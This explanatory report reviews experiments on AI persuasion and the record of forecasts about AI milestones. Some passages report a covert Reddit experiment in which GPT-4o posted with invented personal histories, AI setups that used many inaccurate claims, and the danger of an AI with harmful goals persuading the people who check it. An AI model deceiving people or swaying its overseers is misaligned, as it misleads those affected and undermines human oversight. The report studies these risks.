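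Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalization and the use of evidence separately in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.43 points to its effect. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence added much more. The effect was then 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

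Their results also suggest that training compute is a poor proxy for persuasiveness. They estimated that ten times as much compute would add about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI gave them different final training. A small open model went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model, trained to predict what would change people's minds, chose its replies. That put it level with the less persuasive version of GPT-4o. A forecaster who watched only the largest models could miss an advance like this.

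Models were generally most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. In the most persuasive setups, AI made about 22 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of 6, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because people can't produce information nearly as fast, which, unlike Altman's forecast, gives a reason that an experiment could test.

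### AI against the professionals

Several of the same researchers ran that experiment within a year. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change the minds of British participants in text conversations, without telling them whether they were talking to a human. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations. The first three measured attitudes:

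| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
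| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

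The researchers then made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The 2025 prediction was therefore right about both the result and the reason, which is rare among checkable forecasts of AI abilities. But the same group made the prediction, ran the test, and instructed the AI to use the strategy that its earlier work had found best, so the test isn't an independent confirmation. The setting also favoured AI, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and this stopped the debaters from using arguments they had written in advance.

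The estimate for compute is harder to check. AI's average effect was about 13 points in 2026, up from 10.6 with similar instructions in the earlier study. But the debaters had picked topics they expected to argue well, and the conversations were longer, so bigger models may not explain the increase.

AI can also win these contests without being better than people at working out what someone thinks. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the target was a simple program, and persuaders had to ask it questions to discover what information and preferences it had been given. People did better at this than language models.

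### What people do, and what lasts

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise. The confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be below two or above ten.

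*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions, which required a name and email address to sign. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with an AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Neither experiment compared the AI with human persuaders.

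The instructions and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of instructions and model, the correlation between opinion change and signing was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the data are also consistent with a true correlation of 0.5, but other results also suggest that the two effects differ. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but it increased signing mainly among people who did. A forecaster who relied on attitude studies could therefore be wrong about both which AI systems will get people to act and whom they will influence.

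Most of the change in attitudes fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their contests with human experts, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

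An effect that kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month would be practically gone after ten months:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.01%

About 14% of the AI's effect remained. A small part of the change may therefore last much longer than the rest, although the two studies used different models and topics. The AI's remaining lead over people was 1.5 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). That lead would be more useful to a campaign if repeated conversations increased it, but these experiments didn't test whether they do.

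### Outside the laboratory

A campaign first has to get people to talk to its AI. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives a lower figure from elsewhere, with 73 out of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI.

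At the midterm campaign's rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If one in ten of those long conversations changed a vote (an invented figure), the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes. Doubling the reply rate to 3.4% would help as much as making the AI twice as persuasive.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. A conversation with a chatbot costs almost nothing, but Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the cost of reaching voters is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods (cited in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). A saving of 25–52% would matter to any campaign, but it is much smaller than the difference in price between a chatbot and a canvasser.

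The evidence from elections is weak. Researchers had AI systems talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Tadepalli, the effects were several times as large as those of typical political ads, but these voters had agreed to take part in a study. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms and then did about four points worse than polls had suggested in key races. But an AI-generated video is very different from a conversation, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

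Tadepalli's other example is covert propaganda. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. This is reassuring about those five, but the most successful operations may have gone undetected.

One experiment outside the laboratory found a larger effect than laboratory tests did. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how OpenAI contractors compared GPT-4o's arguments with those of people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions, and placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the forum itself, its accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of users. The posts included invented personal histories, such as that of a trauma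 counsellor. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the deception made it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. However, the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to get their attention.

### Was Altman right?

The answer depends on what "superhuman persuasion" means:

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
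|---|---|---|
| AI changes opinions in text conversations more than human experts do | AI led every group | Met |
| AI does this at human length and speed | AI tied with coached debaters | Not met |
| AI gets people to act more than professionals do | AI raised more money, in gifts of up to £1 | Met for small gifts |
| AI influences the public more than the best human persuaders do | Few people reply, and no election clearly turned on it | Not met |

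By the first definition, Altman's forecast looks good. AI had out-persuaded expert humans by May 2026. It was not yet superhuman at everything, since even in November none of the systems that Epoch AI tested on its own work met the company's standard for employees. Whether AI reached this level of persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence depends on when that intelligence arrives.

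The second definition may seem unfair to AI, since everyone accepts speed as a reason to call calculators superhuman at arithmetic. A campaign that uses text messages also has no reason to slow its AI down. But speed is much less useful in a short advertisement or a face-to-face meeting, so the tie with the debaters is a better guide to how AI would do there.

Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, shaping public opinion and inventing ideologies. By that standard, Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional, giving more weight to its limited visible influence than to the experiments. Superhuman persuasion would mean being clearly better than people like Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. If this is what Altman meant, his forecast has not come true, and the order could even be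 reversed, with AI surpassing people at most intellectual work while still struggling to get voters to answer a text.

But visible influence is an imperfect measure of ability, because even a brilliant canvasser can't persuade voters they can't reach. A useful test would make getting attention part of the task. For example, a campaign could randomly assign voters to receive texts from an AI, texts from trained volunteers or no texts, then use public records to compare how many in each group voted. Counting everyone the campaign tried to contact, including those who never replied, would show whether AI is better at getting voters' attention and persuading them to vote, taken together. This would measure only turnout, so a separate survey would be needed to measure changes of opinion.

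### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to dangerous abilities, originally listed persuasion as a category of risk alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the policy. An open Metaculus question then depended on a rating the company no longer tracked. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

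The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and tests that closely track the potential for it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must be unable to cause it without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes OpenAI as saying that persuasion did not fit these criteria, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on identifying AI-generated content.

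The experiments give OpenAI some support. They can measure changes in opinion precisely, but an opinion rating taken minutes after a chat doesn't closely track the potential for mass harm. Most effects also fade within months, which makes the harm look easier to remedy. But some decisions, such as election results, stand even if the people who made them change their minds a month later.

Mowshowitz called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe said that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues raise a different danger, that an AI system with harmful goals could try to influence the people whose job is to check it. Neither the fading of opinions nor new laws would do much about this.

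Those people are in much the same position as the participants in the experiments. They read long, detailed text from an AI system because that is their job, so the low reply rates that limit AI's influence on voters don't protect them. The system might also need to persuade only a few of them, once, and the effect would have to last only until they approved something.

Parts of this danger remain in the 2025 framework under other names. The framework has research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track fully. One covers AI that deceives people to undermine safeguards, and another covers long autonomous operations, including tricking people where necessary. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again, this time after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold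 for cyberattacks.

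## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

Few forecasts of autonomy, research taste or persuasion are old enough to check, but people have been predicting other AI milestones for decades. Some were scores on existing tests, and others were events described only in words, with no test, such as AI writing a good school essay. Most of the known misses since 2021 have underestimated AI progress, although the early worry was that experts expected too much too soon.

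### Dates for human-level AI

The oldest predictions give a date for human-level AI but no test for whether it has arrived. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date they could reduce to a single year. Only 15 of these had already failed and the rest were still open, so they could measure little about accuracy and instead compared experts' dates with other people's. They reported that 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and concluded that expertise added nothing.

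Sarma and colleagues still cite this result, but the comparison rests on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread the "expert authority" column, one of eight that described how each person reached their prediction. An expert who gave detailed arguments could therefore count as a non-expert, and several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

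When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who had made them, the groups looked different:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data is very sparse, and a difference between groups doesn't show which group was right. People working on human-level AI may have expected it soon because they knew more, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that this selection could make a group's median forecast about two decades earlier.

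Predictions of "about 20 years" made in the 1960s were wrong. The same prediction made in 2010 points to 2030, which many forecasters now consider plausible. If it comes true, the people who made it may not have reasoned any better than those who made it in the 1960s.

### Milestones described in words

In 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked 352 AI researchers about 32 narrower milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that the researchers expected many of these milestones within ten years, so comparing their forecasts with what happened would eventually show how reliable experts were.

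*Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in Asterisk, graded the forecasts and judged that overall the experts had got the speed of progress "just right", but some of their errors cancelled out. Their median forecast for AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, and AI could do it by 2022. They expected AI to fold laundry and beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2022, but in 2023 it could do neither. An average error near zero across all 32 milestones is therefore less useful to someone who needs a forecast for one of them, such as a school that wants to know when its pupils could use AI to write their essays.

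AI Impacts ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts it among the cases in which experts underestimated AI progress. AI Impacts reports that in the next survey, in October 2023, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. The largest change was in the date for automating all human labour, which moved from 2164 to 2116.

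One revision of this size may mean that researchers had learned something important. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters aren't using all the evidence they have, because if they were, nobody should be able to guess which way they will move next. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years, so a reader who had noticed this in 2022 could have predicted the 2023 revision.

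The combined forecasts in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments, fine-tune a language model without help, and write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work. AI agents that can write a working C compiler can almost certainly do the first two, so those forecasts were at least a year or two too late. The song is harder to judge because the result depends on which listeners and musician are chosen.

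### Scores on existing tests

Forecasts of test scores are easier to grade. Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks the field, ran an early forecasting tournament from December 2018 to December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about technical benchmarks and landmark events. The average Brier score on the questions that had resolved was 0.146. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, while a well-calibrated forecaster who was always 82% sure would score about 0.146. The result is respectable, but the 0.25 baseline represents someone who knows nothing, and many of the questions were still open.

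In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores a year ahead on two hard benchmarks: MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best AI to score about 13% on MATH by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50%. Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, and the forecasters' predictions were again too low, though AI experts' predictions were even lower.

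The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put some of the same benchmarks to its experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
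| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. But the same language models were behind progress on all of these tests, so any one outcome made the others much more likely. With the strongest possible link, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The experts' probabilities give a range of about 0.2% to 8.6%. The superforecasters were clearly too confident that progress would be slow, but a single mistake may explain all four misses.

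The experts' better result on AI may not mean they understood technology better. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost more than either group expected, and the experts' forecast was lower than the superforecasters'. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but both sets expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

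Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple baseline forecasts, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend forecast.

This result covers every subject in the tournament, including many unlikely events that didn't happen. "No change" is a very good forecast for those events, but it must have been a poor one for the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. The result therefore doesn't show that the two rules work equally well for AI.

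The organisers also checked whether accurate short-term forecasters had different views about the long-term risks to humanity, and found no correlation. Someone's record on questions about 2024 therefore gives little reason to trust or distrust their estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. However, only 38 of the 172 questions have resolved, so each participant's accuracy score depends heavily on luck, which would hide any weak correlation. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

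Forecasts of test scores in 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the best scores at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%.

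Even on OSWorld, where the best score at the start was 24.5%, forecasters expected about three-quarters of the improvement that took place. No median forecast missed by anything close to the 37 points of Steinhardt's first MATH question. The forecasters of 2025 had seen the earlier surprises, and they were forecasting only about a year ahead.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The improvement didn't last, or at least didn't extend to longer-range forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, so he could include his own forecasts.

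Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the groups that underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though Todd thinks only slightly. Someone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

FrontierMath is Todd's clearest example. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel, but his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than what participants in the other survey had expected for the end of 2025. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's averages, but AI reached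 53% a year before that date.

He did better on his five formal forecasts. Three fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. If he gave ranges that should contain the answer half the time, as LEAP does, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get, but five forecasts are far too few to tell whether he is well calibrated.

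The ranking of groups is harder to check than the individual misses. Superforecasters and experts gave numbers in answer to fixed questions, while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, which someone has to interpret. The order has also varied. Experts were further off than professional forecasters in Steinhardt's contests but closer than superforecasters in the tournament that began in 2022. By spring 2026, the LEAP panel's superforecasters were more bullish than its experts about long software tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Choosing which group to trust based on Todd's ranking therefore assumes that the latest order will hold.

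### A Millennium Prize Problem

The largest forecasting error concerned a milestone with no benchmark, although it was easier to recognise than most. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of those problems, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

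Other groups expected a solution sooner. LEAP (2025) put a similar question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or above, and another quarter put it at 30% or below. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance for 2026 alone, only months before the solution.

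These forecasts are hard to compare because one is a date and the others are probabilities over different periods. One way to put them on the same scale is to assume that the chance of a solution was the same every year. A median 30 years away then implies a yearly chance of:

1 − 0.5^(1/30) ≈ 2.3%

The same calculation for the other forecasts gives:

| Forecasters | Forecast | Implied chance per year | Implied date for even odds |
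|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median about 2054 | 2% | 2054 |
| Todd, 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 | 3% | Late 2040s |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% | 2037 |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 | 10% | 2033 |

The assumption is crude, since most forecasters probably thought that the chance would rise as AI improved. The questions also differed. LEAP's question counted substantial help from AI, which made a "yes" more likely, while the Clay Mathematics Institute's waiting period made an early "yes" less likely. Even so, the table suggests that forecasters revised their forecasts substantially in under two years and still underestimated AI progress.

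A miss of 28 years may be about as surprising as a 5% event that happened, though it sounds far worse. At 2.3% a year, the chance of a solution within 21 months of the 2024 survey was about 4%. Any forecaster who makes hundreds of predictions will sometimes see a 4% or 5% event happen. By the same reasoning, the 60% forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50%, and the forecasters who made it will get some credit, even though probably few of them expected a solution the following year.

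This was one of several surprises in the same direction, which counts against the forecasters. So does the evidence available by the summer of 2026, when AI had already made rapid progress on FrontierMath. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and having a genuinely new idea.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a similar distinction between insight and "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well, but recommended much wider ranges for insight. As an example of a problem that needs insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. By their reasoning, a forecaster in 2025 should have had a wide range for when the Millennium problems would be solved,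 with more weight on both the next two years and the distant future.

AI may also have blurred the distinction, because a computer can check each mathematical proof, so many attempts can make up for a lack of insight. In this case, progress on a benchmark was a better guide to an ability that had no benchmark than most experts thought.

A few people predicted the result. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who forecast it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but he makes many public statements about AI, so one correct forecast isn't enough to show skill.

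### Why were the forecasts too low?

One of the two reasons Todd gives for his own errors is that AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often put his forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He thinks he should also have given more weight to a further acceleration.

Choosing a median between the two trends was reasonable if he considered them equally likely. Such a median will be too low if the fast trend lasts and too high if it doesn't, so a low forecast alone doesn't show bad judgement. The range around the median matters more, and on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro it was too narrow to include both possibilities.

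There were also good reasons to doubt the faster trend. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training AI on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, would also make it better at messier work. During 2025, it became clear that this mostly wasn't happening, and many people grew more sceptical about AI in general. Some may then have extended their doubts about messy work to mathematics and programming benchmarks, where those doubts didn't apply.

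Todd's second reason is that he misread small improvements. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Todd had treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%. When scores are very low, steady progress can look like almost none. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* says this led many people to expect meaningful progress to take years. Before the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored over 75%.

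Scores can't keep doubling past 50%, so for higher scores forecasters can use the odds, which are the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing. FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The best score was about 2% when the benchmark came out in November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. A forecaster who wanted to predict the score for September 2026 could have extended this in two ways:

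- In percentage points, the score rose by 38 points in 13 months. Another nine months at that rate gives 66%.
- In odds, the score rose from about 0.02 to 0.67, or 33-fold. Another nine months at that rate multiplies the odds by about 11, which gives 88%.

The actual score was 94%, so the second method was much closer. But its forecast also depends on where the trend line starts. o3 scored about 25% soon after the benchmark came out. A forecaster who started from that score would have seen the odds double during 2025, from 0.33 to 0.67, and would have predicted 53%. Todd's second explanation is therefore right but incomplete, because someone who understood the scale perfectly could still have missed badly by giving o3's early result too much weight.

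Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This fits the explanations, but he is judging his own work over less than a year. The fast trend continued during that time, so forecasters who simply raised all their numbers would also have improved.

Alexander reports that some experts think the missed forecasts about AI need no special explanation. Even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong, and the misses may come from a few surprises that affected many questions at once.

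### How much does the record prove?

That objection is partly right, because forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the questions carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A review that lists 20 underestimates may contain little more evidence than two independent ones would, because 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent questions. The forecasting failures of 2025 and 2026 mostly come from a single cause, the faster trend that began in 2024, and they don't show how accurate forecasters would be if that trend broke.

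The track record also covers a short period. Steinhardt's first contest was in 2021, and Todd's review covers 18 months. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had learned to adjust every forecast toward faster progress would start to overestimate it. Forecasters have been too optimistic about climate technology, so they don't seem to underestimate technological progress in general.

Most of the questions that have resolved are about tests, because those are the easiest to settle. A person's record on MATH or FrontierMath is direct evidence of how well they forecast mathematics benchmarks, but weaker evidence of how well they would forecast AI's research taste. The record is more mixed for milestones without a test. AI wrote essays and solved a famous problem sooner than researchers expected, but took longer than they expected to fold laundry. Resolved milestones are also a biased sample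 of all forecast milestones. A forecast is shown to be too slow as soon as AI reaches the milestone early, but it can't be shown to be too fast until its date has passed. Among forecasts for 2030 and 2040, nearly all the early results will therefore be underestimates of AI progress, even if the forecasts as a whole are well calibrated.

Finally, how accurate forecasts appear can depend on which ones a reviewer chooses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked four as missed, all because they expected too much too soon. These included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct forecast was that AI would win a gold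 medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

The ledger suggests that people overestimate AI, while Todd's review suggests that they underestimate it. Both conclusions can be right for the forecasts each source covers, since highly publicized predictions tend to be bold. The grading also differs. In the ledger, a prediction counts as missed if it hasn't come true by its date, even if it comes true a year later. One of the misses is the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By Todd's standard, a six-month prediction that comes true within 18 months is only slightly too optimistic.

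How accurate the scenario *AI 2027* has been depends on the standard used. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that events have moved more slowly than in the scenario, so many of its dated predictions would count as missed under the ledger's method. Yet Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

A fairer review would choose its forecasts before anyone knew the answers, include every forecast that met a stated rule, and measure how early or late each one was. The 2022 tournament and LEAP come closest because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and publish the results regardless of the outcome. In both, forecasters have so far underestimated AI's progress on tests, which is better evidence than any list of famous predictions. But the organisers still chose which questions to ask, and even a complete record of test scores can't show how well people forecast what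 AI does once companies and the public start using it.

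## Are practical effects harder to forecast than test scores?

When an ability has no test, people often forecast its effects instead, such as how much faster programmers will work or how much customers will pay. It is hard to tell whether effects or test scores are more difficult to forecast, because different people usually make the two kinds of forecast. AI Digest, which publishes interactive AI explainers and demonstrations, largely avoided this problem in a survey around the start of 2025. Most of the 421 participants forecast both effects and test scores for the end of the year.

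Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that most participants had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Participants expected fast progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
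|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
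| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

On average, 81% of the forecast ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result, very close to the share that should have, but only 65% did for revenue and public concern. This suggests that practical effects are harder to forecast, or at least that people are too confident about them. But only two questions were about practical effects, and the ranges for Cybench, one of the benchmarks, did worse than those for public concern.

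Some of the accuracy on benchmarks was also luck. OpenAI announced o3 and its high FrontierMath score while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. The combined forecast of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors cancelled out.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. The organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, still more than a quarter below the actual result.

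Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A question about persuasion became void. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, but it is based on only three related questions. The outcomes also depended on OpenAI's judgement, and some participants had expected the company to avoid reporting higher risks.

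### Would AI make programmers faster?

A rating or a revenue figure is only indirect evidence of how much AI helps someone. A randomised trial measures this more directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

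METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They received detailed information about the projects and the experiment, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. For a task that would take an hour without AI, the average forecasts and the result were equivalent to:

| Source | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
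| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

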